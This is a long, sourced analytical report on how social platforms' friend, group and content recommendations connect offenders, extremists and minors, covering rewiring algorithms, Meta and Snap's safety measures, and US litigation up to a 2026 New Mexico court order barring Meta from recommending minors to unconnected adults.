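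A platform can partly avoid this problem by setting a harm limit for each cluster instead of a penalty for each link. If confirmed frauds or removals in Lena's new circle exceeded the limit, the system could stop suggesting its members to each other or to anyone outside it. It would not have to determine whether Carl or Dora had made the circle dangerous. But the limit would take effect only after some harm had occurred, and the system would have to determine where the circle ended.

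### Rewiring recommendations

The most developed algorithms for reducing exposure to harm deal with videos and news articles, not people. *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each video as a node with links to the videos the platform recommends next. It assumes that a viewer follows these links at random, favouring those higher on the list. For each harmful video, it calculates how many harmful videos the viewer would watch on average before reaching a neutral one. If every harmful video has five equally likely recommendations and only one is neutral, the average is five. If two are neutral, the average is 2.5.

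The problem is to choose a few recommendations to replace so that the worst of these averages is as low as possible, while every list keeps a set share of its original relevance. Fabbri and colleagues proved that finding the best answer, or even getting within a fixed factor of it, is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do so for every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore used a greedy method, which repeatedly makes the best single replacement.

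On networks of YouTube videos with five recommendations each, ten replacements reduced the worst average by more than 40%, while each list kept at least 90% of its relevance. In one network, the worst average started at 589 videos. With ten recommendations per video, the reduction reached nearly 80%. On news articles, the reduction was at least 60% after 20 replacements.

The measure stops counting when the viewer reaches a neutral video. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, point out that a viewer who alternates between harmful and neutral videos gets the best possible score, although half of what they watch is harmful. They instead minimise total exposure:

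$$f(G)=\sum_i\sum_j F_{ij}\,c_j$$

$F_{ij}$ is the expected number of times a viewer who starts at item $i$ visits item $j$ before leaving the platform, and $c_j$ is the harmfulness of item $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

This problem is NP-hard too. But if the network has enough safe items, from which no chain of recommendations leads to harm, a greedy method achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in exposure. That guarantee doesn't apply once the lists also have to stay relevant. On YouTube data, the researchers' algorithm still halved exposure by replacing 100 of about 202,000 recommendations, and no list lost more than 5% of its relevance. So few changes had such a large effect because a small number of very prominent videos led to many harmful ones.

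The algorithm had a much weaker effect on news articles, where harmful and harmless items were more closely interwoven. The algorithm also often replaced one harmful video with another when the relevance requirement was strict.

All of these reductions come from simulated viewers who choose at random. Committed extremists don't choose at random, so the methods would probably help people who drift into harmful material more than those who want it. The results also depend on what counts as harmful. Fabbri and colleagues counted the "intellectual dark web", a loose set of controversial commentators, as harmful along with the far right. When Coupette and colleagues extended the harmful label to anti-feminist videos, the earlier method could no longer reduce the measure it was designed to reduce at all.

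To apply Fabbri and colleagues' approach to link suggestions, a platform would have to label people instead of videos, which is harder. A video about bomb-making is equally dangerous whichever page links to it, but a person may be dangerous only to some of the people who see the suggestion. People also change in response to the links they form, whereas Fabbri and colleagues assume a fixed set of videos and recommendations. Replacing a suggestion also doesn't end a friendship that it has already led to.

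### Adding links to reduce polarization

Other algorithms suggest links between people, but mostly to reduce political division. Gehlot and colleagues look for a fixed number of new links that shrink the perception gap as much as possible. They proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. In tests on small networks, though, a greedy method came very close to the best answer.

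Across ten real and artificial networks, adding 100 links with this method reduced the gap by 34.8% on average and increased disagreement between connected people by 5.1%. Both effects were larger on the Twitter network, which used opinions estimated from real tweets. The gap fell by 63.8% and disagreement rose by 27.1%. Choosing links by shared friends reduced the gap by less than 5% in the two networks where the researchers compared the methods, one of them from Facebook. A system built to predict friendships will therefore not produce this benefit unless it is also designed to.

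Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, ask whether users would accept the links that reduce conflict. They define conflict as polarization plus disagreement between friends, and they use a model in which people repeatedly average their own original opinion with what their friends express. Adding a link between $i$ and $j$ then changes conflict by:

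$$\Delta C=-\frac{(z_i-z_j)^2}{1+d_{ij}}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the opinions the two people express, and $d_{ij}$ measures how far apart they are in the network. The result is never positive, so in this model no new link increases conflict.

They then compared 13 ways of recommending links on Reddit and Twitter data. One neural network achieved up to 95% of the possible reduction in conflict on Reddit, while a simple measure of shared friends mostly achieved less than 20%. An algorithm designed only to reduce conflict usually reduced it most, but was the worst at finding users' actual links. The goals of accuracy and conflict reduction therefore only partly overlap.

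The formula also shows why a platform should not use conflict to measure the harms described here. Linking two neo-Nazis with identical opinions changes conflict by zero, and linking an abuser to a child counts as an improvement if they disagree about politics. Wang and Kleinberg found that, in their model, any new link that reduces conflict increases unhappiness, which includes the strain of expressing views one does not hold, because the two always add up to the same total.

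Recent work also casts doubt on the result that new links never increase conflict. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, simulated users with language models that read each other's posts and updated their opinions. Adding links between users who shared many friends generally raised polarization, and so did showing users extra posts from strangers without adding links. The differences were at most 0.12 in the main experiments, where opinions ran from −1 to 1. The simulated users accepted every suggested link and had no memory of earlier posts. Still, the disagreement matters because an algorithm that optimises suggestions using the wrong model of how opinions change could increase polarization.

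Some researchers propose more varied suggestions. Cinus and colleagues simulated three interventions and found that suggesting people with different opinions might reduce echo chambers. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) includes an intervention that gives each user extra links from randomly chosen strangers. A real platform would need rules about which users can be linked before trying this, since some of those strangers would be children.

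Platforms can add varied posts to a user's feed without suggesting new people to connect with. Vendeville, Giovanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up echo chambers via optimal content recommendation*, calculated which posts to insert for 8,277 French Twitter users. When inserted posts made up 2% of each feed, their measure of diversity rose from 0.38 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average share of posts supporting the user's own party fell from 73% in the real data to 50% in their model, but the model put the share at only 55% before any posts were inserted, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the model. Extra posts would also leave existing links between offenders in place.

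### What filters cost small communities

Fraud groups are often private, use coded language and have few ties to outsiders. The same is true of many support groups for people with addictions, groups for gay people in countries that imprison them, and dissident groups. Their members have good reasons to hide, but a classifier that has learned to recognise secrecy may flag these groups too.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate among support groups. Suppose a platform has 99,900 harmless groups, including 2,000 support groups, and its filter wrongly flags 999 of the harmless groups, or 1%. If 400 of those flagged are support groups, the filter has stopped suggesting one support group in five, compared with only about 0.6% of the other harmless groups. Combining flags on individual members would not correct the error, because the classifier would make the same mistake about many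 people in the same group.

People with power over a platform can also misuse a filter deliberately. Coupette and colleagues warn that someone could use their algorithm against minorities or political opponents by giving it a contrived measure of harm. They argue that the platform's existing recommender carries the same risk, and recommend auditing the measure before and during use. A group that the platform stops suggesting may be harder to defend than one it deletes, because members may notice only that fewer people are joining. Someone wrongly flagged can tolerate a filter because it is unobtrusive, but this also makes the mistake harder to challenge.

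One common response is to stop suggesting a group but leave it up, so that people can still search for it and members can still invite others. This is much milder than deletion, but search helps only people who already know what they need. A man who has not admitted that he drinks too much will not search for a group about alcoholism, and a teenager in a small town may not know that a group for people like him exists. Open search also helps offenders, as Krebs's search for fraud groups showed.

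The teenager, like Dan Chappel before Facebook suggested a militia to him, is not looking for a group. A filter can treat the two of them differently only if it distinguishes the militia from the support group. Platforms could have staff check small groups before filtering them, tell administrators when their group stops being suggested, and let them appeal. They could also measure errors separately for support groups, if they had a reliable list of such groups.

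Some of these communities may not want suggestions at all. Facebook uses shared groups to choose friend suggestions, so two members of an addiction group could see each other's real names under People You May Know. A platform could let administrators decide whether it suggests the group to newcomers, and could separately stop using membership to suggest members to each other. The man who drinks too much could then discover the group without Facebook suggesting him to its other members.

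## What platforms changed and whether it worked

Letting administrators decide how a platform treats their group works only if they are honest about what the group is for. In 2020, for example, Facebook said it had stopped recommending political groups. Administrators could tag their groups as political, but almost none of the political groups that Facebook kept recommending had the tag.

### Political and health groups

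In August 2020, Facebook's data scientists judged about 70% of the most active US civic groups unfit to recommend and suggested slowing the growth of groups until staff could deal with the violations. Horwitz reports that managers asked how such restrictions would affect growth, and that the public-policy team resisted action against prominent conservative groups. But before the November election, Facebook stopped recommending groups about politics or social issues, limited how many invitations a member could send each day, and stopped showing previews of a group's posts to prospective members.

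Facebook meant these measures to be temporary and announced few of them. It relaxed some restrictions on groups when the violence it had feared after the vote did not happen, then tightened them again after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Later that month Guy Rosen said that the company had dropped its plans to resume recommending political and health groups.

In October, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress under oath that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup checked this with a panel of more than 1,900 US Facebook users, who used a custom browser that automatically sent its reporters the group recommendations they received. In December, 12 of the 100 groups recommended to the most panelists were political. On 11 January, Facebook repeated that it was not recommending civic groups, but it continued to recommend them to panelists.

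| | Trump voters | Biden voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the panel | 508 | 1,214 | 115 |
| Political groups among the 100 most recommended | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Political groups among the ten most recommended | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share who saw the most recommended political group | 19.9% | 8.1% | None |

One group, "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", appeared in the recommendations of about 97 of the 508 Trump voters. On 30 December its administrator posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol", telling the group's 58,000 members to be in Washington on 6 January.

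The panel was older, whiter and more educated than the US population, so the percentages do not describe Facebook users in general. The Markup also had no figures from before the halt, and Facebook may have been recommending far more political groups then. But the study shows that the recommendations had not stopped. Facebook's spokesman replied that the company had "a clear policy" against such recommendations and was investigating why these groups had appeared.

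Part of the problem was probably that the label "political" is unclear. Of the political groups The Markup identified, only "Dan Crenshaw for POTUS 2024" had tagged itself as political. The administrator of a fan group for Rudy Giuliani, then Trump's lawyer, told reporters, "Politics, I wouldn't say that." The Markup itself counted a group for fans of the comedian John Oliver's current-affairs show as political, but not "Friends of Sidney Powell", named after a lawyer who had tried to overturn the election result in court.

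Facebook did not explain how it classified groups, so it may have used more than the administrators' tags. Even so, The Markup identified most of these groups from their names, descriptions, rules and recent posts. Facebook's staff could have checked the same information for the few hundred groups it recommended most, which would have caught the Owens group.

Friends' membership in the groups explains few of these recommendations. When Facebook recommended a political group to someone on the panel, the group included one of that person's friends only 1.4% of the time for Trump voters and 2.4% for Biden voters. Facebook was therefore probably relying on what people had read or liked, which can bring them into political groups where they know nobody.

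In January 2021 Facebook also stopped recommending any group during its first 21 days. To apply this rule, Facebook needs only a group's start date, which it records itself. On 24 July 2020 the Tech Transparency Project counted 110 boogaloo groups that had started since 30 June. Had the rule been in force that day, it would have kept Facebook from recommending any that began after 3 July. An organiser can get around the rule by waiting three weeks or creating spare groups in advance. The rule also does not cover invitations, which accounted for most joins to "Stop the Steal" groups.

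### "Potentially suspicious" adults

Meta has said several times that it keeps "potentially suspicious" adults and teenagers out of each other's suggestions. It says it introduced restrictions in 2018 and 2021. In written answers to the US Senate, Meta (2024) described the safeguard again as part of the work of a task force it set up in 2023.

Meta set up the task force after the Wall Street Journal's investigation of Instagram sellers. According to Meta's answers, an account may count as suspicious if a teenager has blocked or reported it, or if it repeatedly searches for certain terms. Instagram stopped recommending suspicious adults to each other "in places like Explore and Reels". Facebook stopped suggesting groups in which more than a certain percentage of members were suspicious, and removed groups from search if their members overlapped with those of groups it had already taken down.

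Meta did not disclose what percentage of a group's members can be suspicious before this happens, and an organiser could stay below that percentage by attracting more unsuspecting members.

The evidence from 2023 is unfavourable to Meta. People You May Know was still suggesting minors to suspicious adults until at least the end of that year, according to the internal document quoted by the school districts. The Journal's follow-up tests found Facebook suggesting groups that sexualised children when the task force was already at work. Meta may have introduced some of the new filters later, so these results do not show how well the full set worked.

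Senator Richard Durbin asked Meta whether Instagram still connected and promoted networks of paedophiles. Meta listed its measures without answering yes or no. It said it had removed more than 90,000 suspicious accounts in the last five months of 2023 and over 21,000 groups in the second half of the year, and had removed more than 190,000 groups from search.

Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps*, a statement from July 2026, reports that the company removed over 4 million suspicious accounts in the previous year. That is about 333,000 a month, compared with 18,000 a month in late 2023. Meta credits better technology, though it may also have changed what it counts as suspicious. The removals should have reduced harmful suggestions, since Meta cannot suggest an account it has removed. But Meta issued the statement in response to news reports about advertisements in India,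 and it does not discuss friend or follow suggestions.

These measures also depend on somebody behaving suspiciously first. An offender's new account has no blocks or reports, so Instagram can suggest it to teenagers until users block or report it. According to testimony quoted in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, only 1% of people finish reporting a bad experience on Instagram.

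### The dispute over private accounts

A platform can also protect teenagers by making their accounts private, which does not require it to judge which adults are a risk. The platform may still suggest a teenager to a stranger, but the stranger has to ask to follow the account and cannot see its posts until the teenager agrees.

In 2019, Instagram's researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles, almost all of whom thought new and younger users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on messages and tags from strangers. The growth team predicted that it would "smash engagement".

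By spring 2020 the team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year with private accounts. Another internal estimate was that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in private messages. Together, these estimates imply about 1,300 fewer unwanted interactions for each teenager lost. If Instagram had about 176 million teenage users, as another of its documents implies, it would have lost just under 1% of them and spared the average teenager about 11 unwanted interactions a year.

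Both figures are forecasts, and an unwanted interaction could be anything from spam to grooming. Some of the teenagers who left might have gone to a less safe app. Still, most parents would probably accept that trade-off. Meta did not, and in April 2020 it told its researchers that there would be no new default settings for private accounts.

The researchers then wrote a note supporting the decision. They argued that contact with strangers helps new users make good connections, and that tighter limits would hinder this. The argument has some merit, since an isolated teenager in a small town also has to meet strangers to find people like himself. But according to the school districts, managers had already made the decision and asked the researchers for a story to justify it. One researcher privately wrote that Meta should "man up and default people".

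In August 2020 Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching private accounts. Only the growth team objected, predicting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years. Meta again decided against launching them. The school districts selected these documents to support their lawsuit, but the documents include the growth team's own forecasts, so they are good evidence of what the company expected to gain and lose.

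Meta introduced a weaker version in 2021. It applied only to new users under 16, who saw a screen with the private option already selected but could choose a public account instead. That March, Meta also announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them.

An internal emergency in February 2022 revealed that adults were still sending half of all the message requests that teenagers received. The system did not block senders whose age Meta could not predict, senders who had given no age, or senders outside the United States who claimed to be teenagers. Groomers often claim to be minors, and an internal document described Meta's age models as "totally blind to this extraordinarily obvious exploit".

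Meta could have treated senders of unknown age as adults. That would have stopped some teenagers from messaging each other, but only until they followed each other. Meta instead let these senders through, so an adult who gave no age could get past the rule more easily than one who gave their true age.

### Teen Accounts

Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and by the end of the year had made existing teenagers' accounts private by default, five years after its researcher recommended it. Teenagers can receive messages only from people they follow or are already connected to, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

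5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights charity, tested Instagram's new teen accounts between January and April 2025. Its report, *Is Instagram now safe for teens?* (2025), describes three accounts with birth dates that made their owners 14 to 17. Instagram accepted the dates without further checks and immediately suggested accounts owned by adults. It kept encouraging the test users to connect with strangers, and some received follow requests as soon as they signed up.

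Three accounts are too few to show how common this is, and 5Rights did not claim they could. The testers had also chosen music, fashion and sport as interests, so some of the suggested adults may have been singers or athletes with millions of teenage followers. A second test is more informative because it covered what happens after a teenager follows a suggestion.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, ran a first round of tests in March 2025 and a second with the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy in June and July. They set up test accounts posing as teenagers, parents and malicious strangers, then tried to get past each safety feature Meta had announced. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* reports that, of the 24 features concerning unwanted contact or conduct, 13 were no longer available or had serious flaws, six gave partial protection and five worked as advertised.

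In March, an adult account could message a teenager who did not follow it, four years after Meta had promised to prevent this. Meta had fixed the problem by the second round, but Instagram was still suggesting that teenagers follow adults they did not know, including some in other countries. Once a teenager follows one of these adults, the adult can message the teenager.

Suppose a man of 40 tries to message a girl of 14 who does not follow him, and Instagram blocks the message. If Instagram then suggests him to her and she follows him, the block no longer applies. A suggestion can therefore lead to messages that would otherwise be blocked, even when the rule works as Meta described it. The testers also found that some follow requests from adult strangers triggered a warning, but that Instagram gave no warning when it was the one suggesting the stranger.

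None of this clearly breaks Meta's promise about suggestions, which covers only adults it has identified as suspicious. The tests did not establish that any of the suggested adults was dangerous, or how often real teenagers follow such suggestions. Fairplay is campaigning for stricter laws, though Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse legislation. When the Wall Street Journal used test accounts in 2024 to study sexual videos shown to teenagers, Meta called it "an artificial experiment". That is a reasonable objection to estimates of how often something happens, but a weak one here, because a single test account can show that Instagram's rules allow it to suggest adult strangers to teenagers.

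In November 2026 Meta began extending its age-estimation system worldwide. The system looks for accounts that appear to belong to teenagers aged 13 to 17 and gives them Teen Account protections, even if the users registered with adult birth dates, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026). Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta linked the expansion to an agreement with 52 US state and territorial attorneys general.

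This should help a 14-year-old girl who has claimed to be 19. It would do less about a 40-year-old man who claims to be 15, because finding adults who pose as teenagers is a different task. If the system accepted his claim, he would get a Teen Account too.

In December Meta also began letting US teenagers opt out of Instagram's algorithm under a settlement with the states. *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) puts the settlement at several billion dollars. If past behaviour is a guide, few teenagers are likely to opt out. According to the school districts, only 0.08% of young users turned on an earlier tool that limited comments and messages from strangers. Protections that are on by default will reach far more teenagers. Meta told the Senate that 99% of those it had placed in the strictest setting for sensitive content were still using it a year later.

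### Snapchat and Telegram

Snapchat launched Quick Add in 2015. The algorithm still used no information about age in December 2021, according to an internal document that the school districts quote. The following month, Snap announced its rule that Quick Add would show minors only to people who shared a certain number of friends with them.

The announced rule limited who could see a minor in Quick Add but didn't cover the suggestions that minors themselves received. That may be why Snap's testers still received "random" suggestions when they posed as new users under 18 in 2023. If a child adds one of these strangers, the two are connected, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

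The rule also could not protect a child who had given a false age. According to Snap's documents, the Quick Add protections rely on "knowing the age of the user reliably". The documents also describe an offender who used the feature to groom a girl who had registered as 22, so the system would have treated her as an adult.

The school districts call Snap's changes largely ineffective and cite a 2023 survey by Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on media. Of the girls surveyed, who were 11 to 15, 57% said strangers on Snapchat had contacted them in ways that made them uncomfortable. The survey does not show that the changes failed, because some of the contact may have happened before 2022 or had nothing to do with Quick Add. Snap's lawyers have described the app as primarily for people who already know each other in real life. But Snap's own research in 2021 found teenagers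 accepting strangers from Quick Add to raise their Snapchat scores and get more views.

Telegram had more success when it removed Zoomerwaffen, the neo-Nazi channel, from other channels' suggestions. It did not have to guess anyone's age or rely on the channel's own description. But a restriction on one channel would not apply to a replacement channel with the same subscribers, and the study ended too soon afterwards to show whether one appeared.

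### Why some measures leaked

The measures that worked best relied on facts the platform had recorded itself. Instagram records whether a teenager follows an adult, and its block on messages worked in tests after Meta fixed its software. Telegram knew which channel it wanted to stop suggesting. Facebook records when a group began, so the 21-day rule should also be hard to evade by lying, though an organiser can wait out the 21 days.

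Measures that rely on users to describe themselves give the people they are meant to restrict a reason to lie. An administrator who wants a bigger group has no reason to tag it as political, and an offender who wants to meet children can benefit from posing as a child. Many teenagers also lie about their age, usually to get access to features rather than to harm anyone. Better age estimates can therefore catch some false ages, even if they do little about offenders.

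Classifiers do not depend on users being honest, but they need evidence, which often comes from earlier victims. The platform can also still suggest anyone they have not flagged. A rule against suggesting unconnected adults to teenagers would prevent those suggestions wherever the ages are correct, but it would make it harder for some teenagers to find a favourite singer. An exception for well-known public accounts would solve most of that problem, as long as following an account did not let its owner message the teenager.

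Even a simple rule can stop working. Meta announced its block on messages from adults in March 2021, found large gaps in February 2022, and still had a failure in March 2025, which it fixed by the summer. A test on any one of those dates would have been misleading about how well the block worked on the others.

Meta could measure the suggestions directly by repeating its 2022 audit, which counted 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults suggested to teenagers in one day. If it used the same definition and published the result, parents could see whether Teen Accounts had reduced the number. It could also count all the unconnected adults it suggested to teenagers, flagged or not, because the number of flagged adults would also fall if its classifier missed more offenders.

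## Who is legally responsible for a suggested connection

Meta made most of these changes voluntarily, so it can reverse them. One sentence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, largely determines whether an American court can order a platform to change its suggestions or pay for the harm they cause.

### Whose speech is a friend suggestion?

Under Section 230(c)(1) of the US Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a lie about a dentist on Facebook, the dentist can sue the customer but not Facebook, even if Facebook leaves the lie up.

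In its 2026 ruling against Meta, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court used a common three-part test for immunity under Section 230. A defendant is immune if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information came from somebody else. Facebook meets the first condition, but the other two are hard to apply to a friend suggestion. When Facebook suggests Carl to Lena, Carl has supplied his name and photograph, but Facebook wrote "People You May Know" and picked Lena out of millions of users to see it. Carl did not ask for an introduction. Section 230 covers the suggestion if it is just another way of displaying Carl's profile, but not if it is Facebook's own statement or something Facebook did.

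A platform that loses this protection is liable only if the person suing shows that the suggestion broke some other law and caused the harm.

### Force v. Facebook

The families of four Americans killed in Hamas attacks, and a fifth American who survived one, sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act. They argued that Facebook had done more than leave Hamas's posts up. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary of the case, they accused it of "brokering" links among terrorists. Rivkin Radler's *Facebook Finds Refuge in Section 230, at Least for Now* says this "matchmaking" argument covered both the news feed and friend suggestions.

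The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Facebook in 2019. The majority found no legal authority for saying that a service stops being a publisher when it uses algorithms to match material to users. Publishers have always decided what to show and where, and the majority held that a service is still acting as a publisher when it uses an algorithm to do this well. The majority also worried that the plaintiffs' reading of Section 230 would leave the law with little to protect, because almost every website arranges other people's material somehow.

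Chief Judge Robert Katzmann joined most of the opinion in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* but not its treatment of suggestions. In his partial dissent, Katzmann (2019) asks the reader to imagine being a published author. An acquaintance who has read all of the author's work, and also a stranger's, gives the author the stranger's contact details and later suggests more people. Courthouse News quotes Katzmann's conclusion that this acquaintance may be a matchmaker but is not the publisher of the other authors' work.

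Katzmann also wrote, in a passage quoted by Bloomberg, that Facebook was "proactively creating networks of people", and he argued that several suggestions together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Lena's case shows how this can happen. Finn scored zero with her at the start but headed her list once she had accepted Carl and Dora.

Katzmann cited as evidence the research by Waters and Postings on Islamic State supporters, along with news reports that Facebook had introduced thousands of them to one another. The study cannot support that number, but his legal argument does not depend on it, because the number of introductions does not affect whether making them is Facebook's own act.

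The majority's view of publishing fits the news feed better than it fits friend suggestions. The closest thing to a friend suggestion in a newspaper is a personal advertisement, but the person in it wrote it for strangers to read, and the newspaper prints the same advertisement for everyone. People You May Know chooses which users to show a person to, and that person may not know it is happening. The majority's decision still stood after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 18 May 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's *Force v. Facebook Inc*.

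### Dyroff and the "neutral tool"

Also in 2019, the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled in a case over the death of Wesley Greer, who used Experience Project, a website with discussion groups. Greer died after taking heroin laced with fentanyl, sold to him by a dealer he met through the site. His mother, Kristanalea Dyroff, alleged that the site's algorithms analysed users' posts and steered him towards groups about heroin and towards the dealer, according to *Dyroff v. Experience Project, et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

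Judge Dorothy Nelson, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, called the facts tragic but found the website's operator immune. Justia's *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group* (2019) explains that this was because the recommendations and notifications were "content-neutral tools" that helped users communicate. The site would have recommended a group about heroin in the same way as a group about gardening.

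Carl's Adamic-Adar score was also the same whether his friends restored harpsichords or sold stolen cards. The court treated this kind of neutrality as a reason to protect the operator, but it is why an ordinary suggestion system can connect criminals. A platform could conclude that it is legally safer not to find out what its suggestions lead to. A separate provision of Section 230 protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, which reduces the incentive not to find out but doesn't reward a platform for measuring the harm.

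### What the Supreme Court left open

The Supreme Court left the question open in Gonzalez v. Google. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State attackers in Paris in 2015, sued over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. In May 2023 the justices sent the case back without deciding what Section 230 covers, because they thought the family's claim would probably fail anyway.

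They based this on Twitter v. Taamneh, decided the same day, which held that platforms had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by hosting the group's material and recommending it with algorithms that treated it like any other content. The plaintiffs in Force might therefore have lost even if Katzmann had persuaded his colleagues.

Lower courts have since disagreed. Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. The Third Circuit ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own "expressive activity", which Section 230 does not cover. The court built on a Supreme Court decision from the previous month that a platform's selection of posts can be its own constitutionally protected speech. A company that uses this argument to resist state regulation cannot easily claim that the selection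 is someone else's speech when a parent sues.

On this reasoning, a friend suggestion should be easier to attribute to the platform than a recommended video, since a user made the video. But if the suggestion is the platform's speech, the platform can raise a First Amendment defense, which may still block a plaintiff who wins on Section 230.

Two federal appeals courts sided with platforms in February 2025. The Fourth Circuit rejected a suit blaming Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The Ninth Circuit rejected a suit from a boy who had joined Grindr, a dating app for gay men, at 15 by claiming to be an adult. He said the app had matched him with men who raped him. The court followed Dyroff and treated the matching as a neutral tool. Of all these cases, the Grindr case comes closest to a platform suggesting a child to an adult.

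In another group of rulings, courts ask whether the platform could have prevented the harm without changing anything its users post. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast users were travelling, which allegedly encouraged them to drive dangerously. Nevada's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to TikTok's addictive features in 2025. Facebook can stop suggesting Carl to Lena without changing his profile, so a claim about suggestions might pass this test. But the Grindr ruling shows that the Ninth Circuit may still treat a match as a way of displaying profiles.

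### New Mexico's verdict

New Mexico designed its case to avoid Section 230. According to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the complaint, filed in December 2023, "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher". Instead, the state sued over Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products. The court split the case into a jury trial on deception and a second trial, before a judge alone, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance.

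In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away had they known. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The penalty is therefore for what Meta told its users and failed to tell them, and a company that made the same suggestions but described the danger honestly might have avoided it.

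### The public-nuisance judgment

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the right to fairly clean air. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard this part of the case in May and ruled on 6 August. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could make a factory stop its emissions but not close it or take over its production. Biedscheid agreed and used the comparison against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution, which spread into schools, hospitals and police work.

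In *A view from DC*, a commentary for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan calls this theory of liability the first of its kind. Biedscheid did, however, rely on a precedent from outside technology, a California ruling that makers of lead paint had to pay into a fund to clean up homes.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a similar fund. This includes $420 million for treatment, mostly for mental health, and $90 million for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years because a longer one would have paid for harm that doesn't exist yet. He also reduced the amount because other companies share the blame. The state's own witness had named Snapchat as the main platform for sextortion.

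### Paragraph 143

Paragraph 143 is the part of the order that directly changes suggestions. Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18, private or public, to an unconnected adult. Adults can still search for a child by name, so a grandmother can find her grandson. Unconnected adults also may not message minors. Only a parent or guardian can agree to loosen a minor's default settings, unless the minor is legally emancipated.

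Before the trial, the state had asked for a ban on recommending minors to adults and a requirement to link every minor's account to a guardian's, according to Fortune (2026). Biedscheid granted the ban but not the linking requirement.

This is a fixed rule about pairs, so Meta does not have to decide which adults are suspicious. The order also requires Meta to maintain its previously voluntary Teen Account features for five years. During that time, Meta may not weaken the minimum protections without the state's written agreement or the court's permission.

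Paragraph 143 bars Meta from suggesting a child to an adult but does not expressly bar it from suggesting an adult to a child. Instagram was still suggesting adults to children in tests in 2025. If a 14-year-old girl follows a man Instagram suggests, she may no longer count as unconnected to him, which would lift the block on his messages. This is less likely on Facebook, where the order limits minors' friends to other minors by default. Paragraph 143 also does not mention group recommendations, which could bring the same two people together.

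The paragraph may also be too broad, because it provides that minors' private accounts "shall not be recommended" without limiting this to recommendations to adults. Since the order makes minors' accounts private by default, a literal reading would stop Instagram from suggesting most teenagers to their classmates.

Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but found that he could not order Meta to collect data from children under 13 to check their ages, because federal privacy law requires parental consent for that. He thought Meta could check people near 18 much more easily, because many have a driving licence or a long record of online activity. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot tell the exact age, it must treat the user as a minor. This rule does not stop adults from posing as teenagers.

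### Why the judge left content ranking alone

Judge Biedscheid accepted that Meta's content recommendations could draw users into harmful "rabbit holes". Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could include safety and well-being in what its algorithms optimise for. Yet the judge ordered no changes to how Meta ranks posts, to autoplay or to endless scrolling.

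The judge refused to order changes to these features partly because they determine how users see other people's posts, so such an order would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He was also concerned about competition, because Meta's rivals use the same features and were not parties to the case. And he found the state's proposals for the algorithms "vague and aspirational", with no objective standard Meta could meet. He compared adopting them to putting a factory in receivership. For similar reasons, he refused to appoint a monitor to oversee child safety and told Meta to report to the court twice a year instead.

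A ban on suggesting children to adult strangers avoids most of these problems. Anyone can check whether Instagram has broken it, no posts are removed, and Meta would probably lose little business. Biedscheid also considered it the most important remedy for exploitation, and concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents did the most significant harm in sextortion, grooming and similar abuse.

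His distinction is not clear-cut. Later in the order he grants "no abatement relief" on the design of Meta's algorithms, but to obey paragraph 143 Meta must at least add a filter to them. He presumably meant that he would not tell Meta what its algorithms should optimise. A suggested profile also contains a name and photograph that the child supplied, so Meta can argue that the ban restricts how it displays users' information, which was his reason for leaving content ranking alone.

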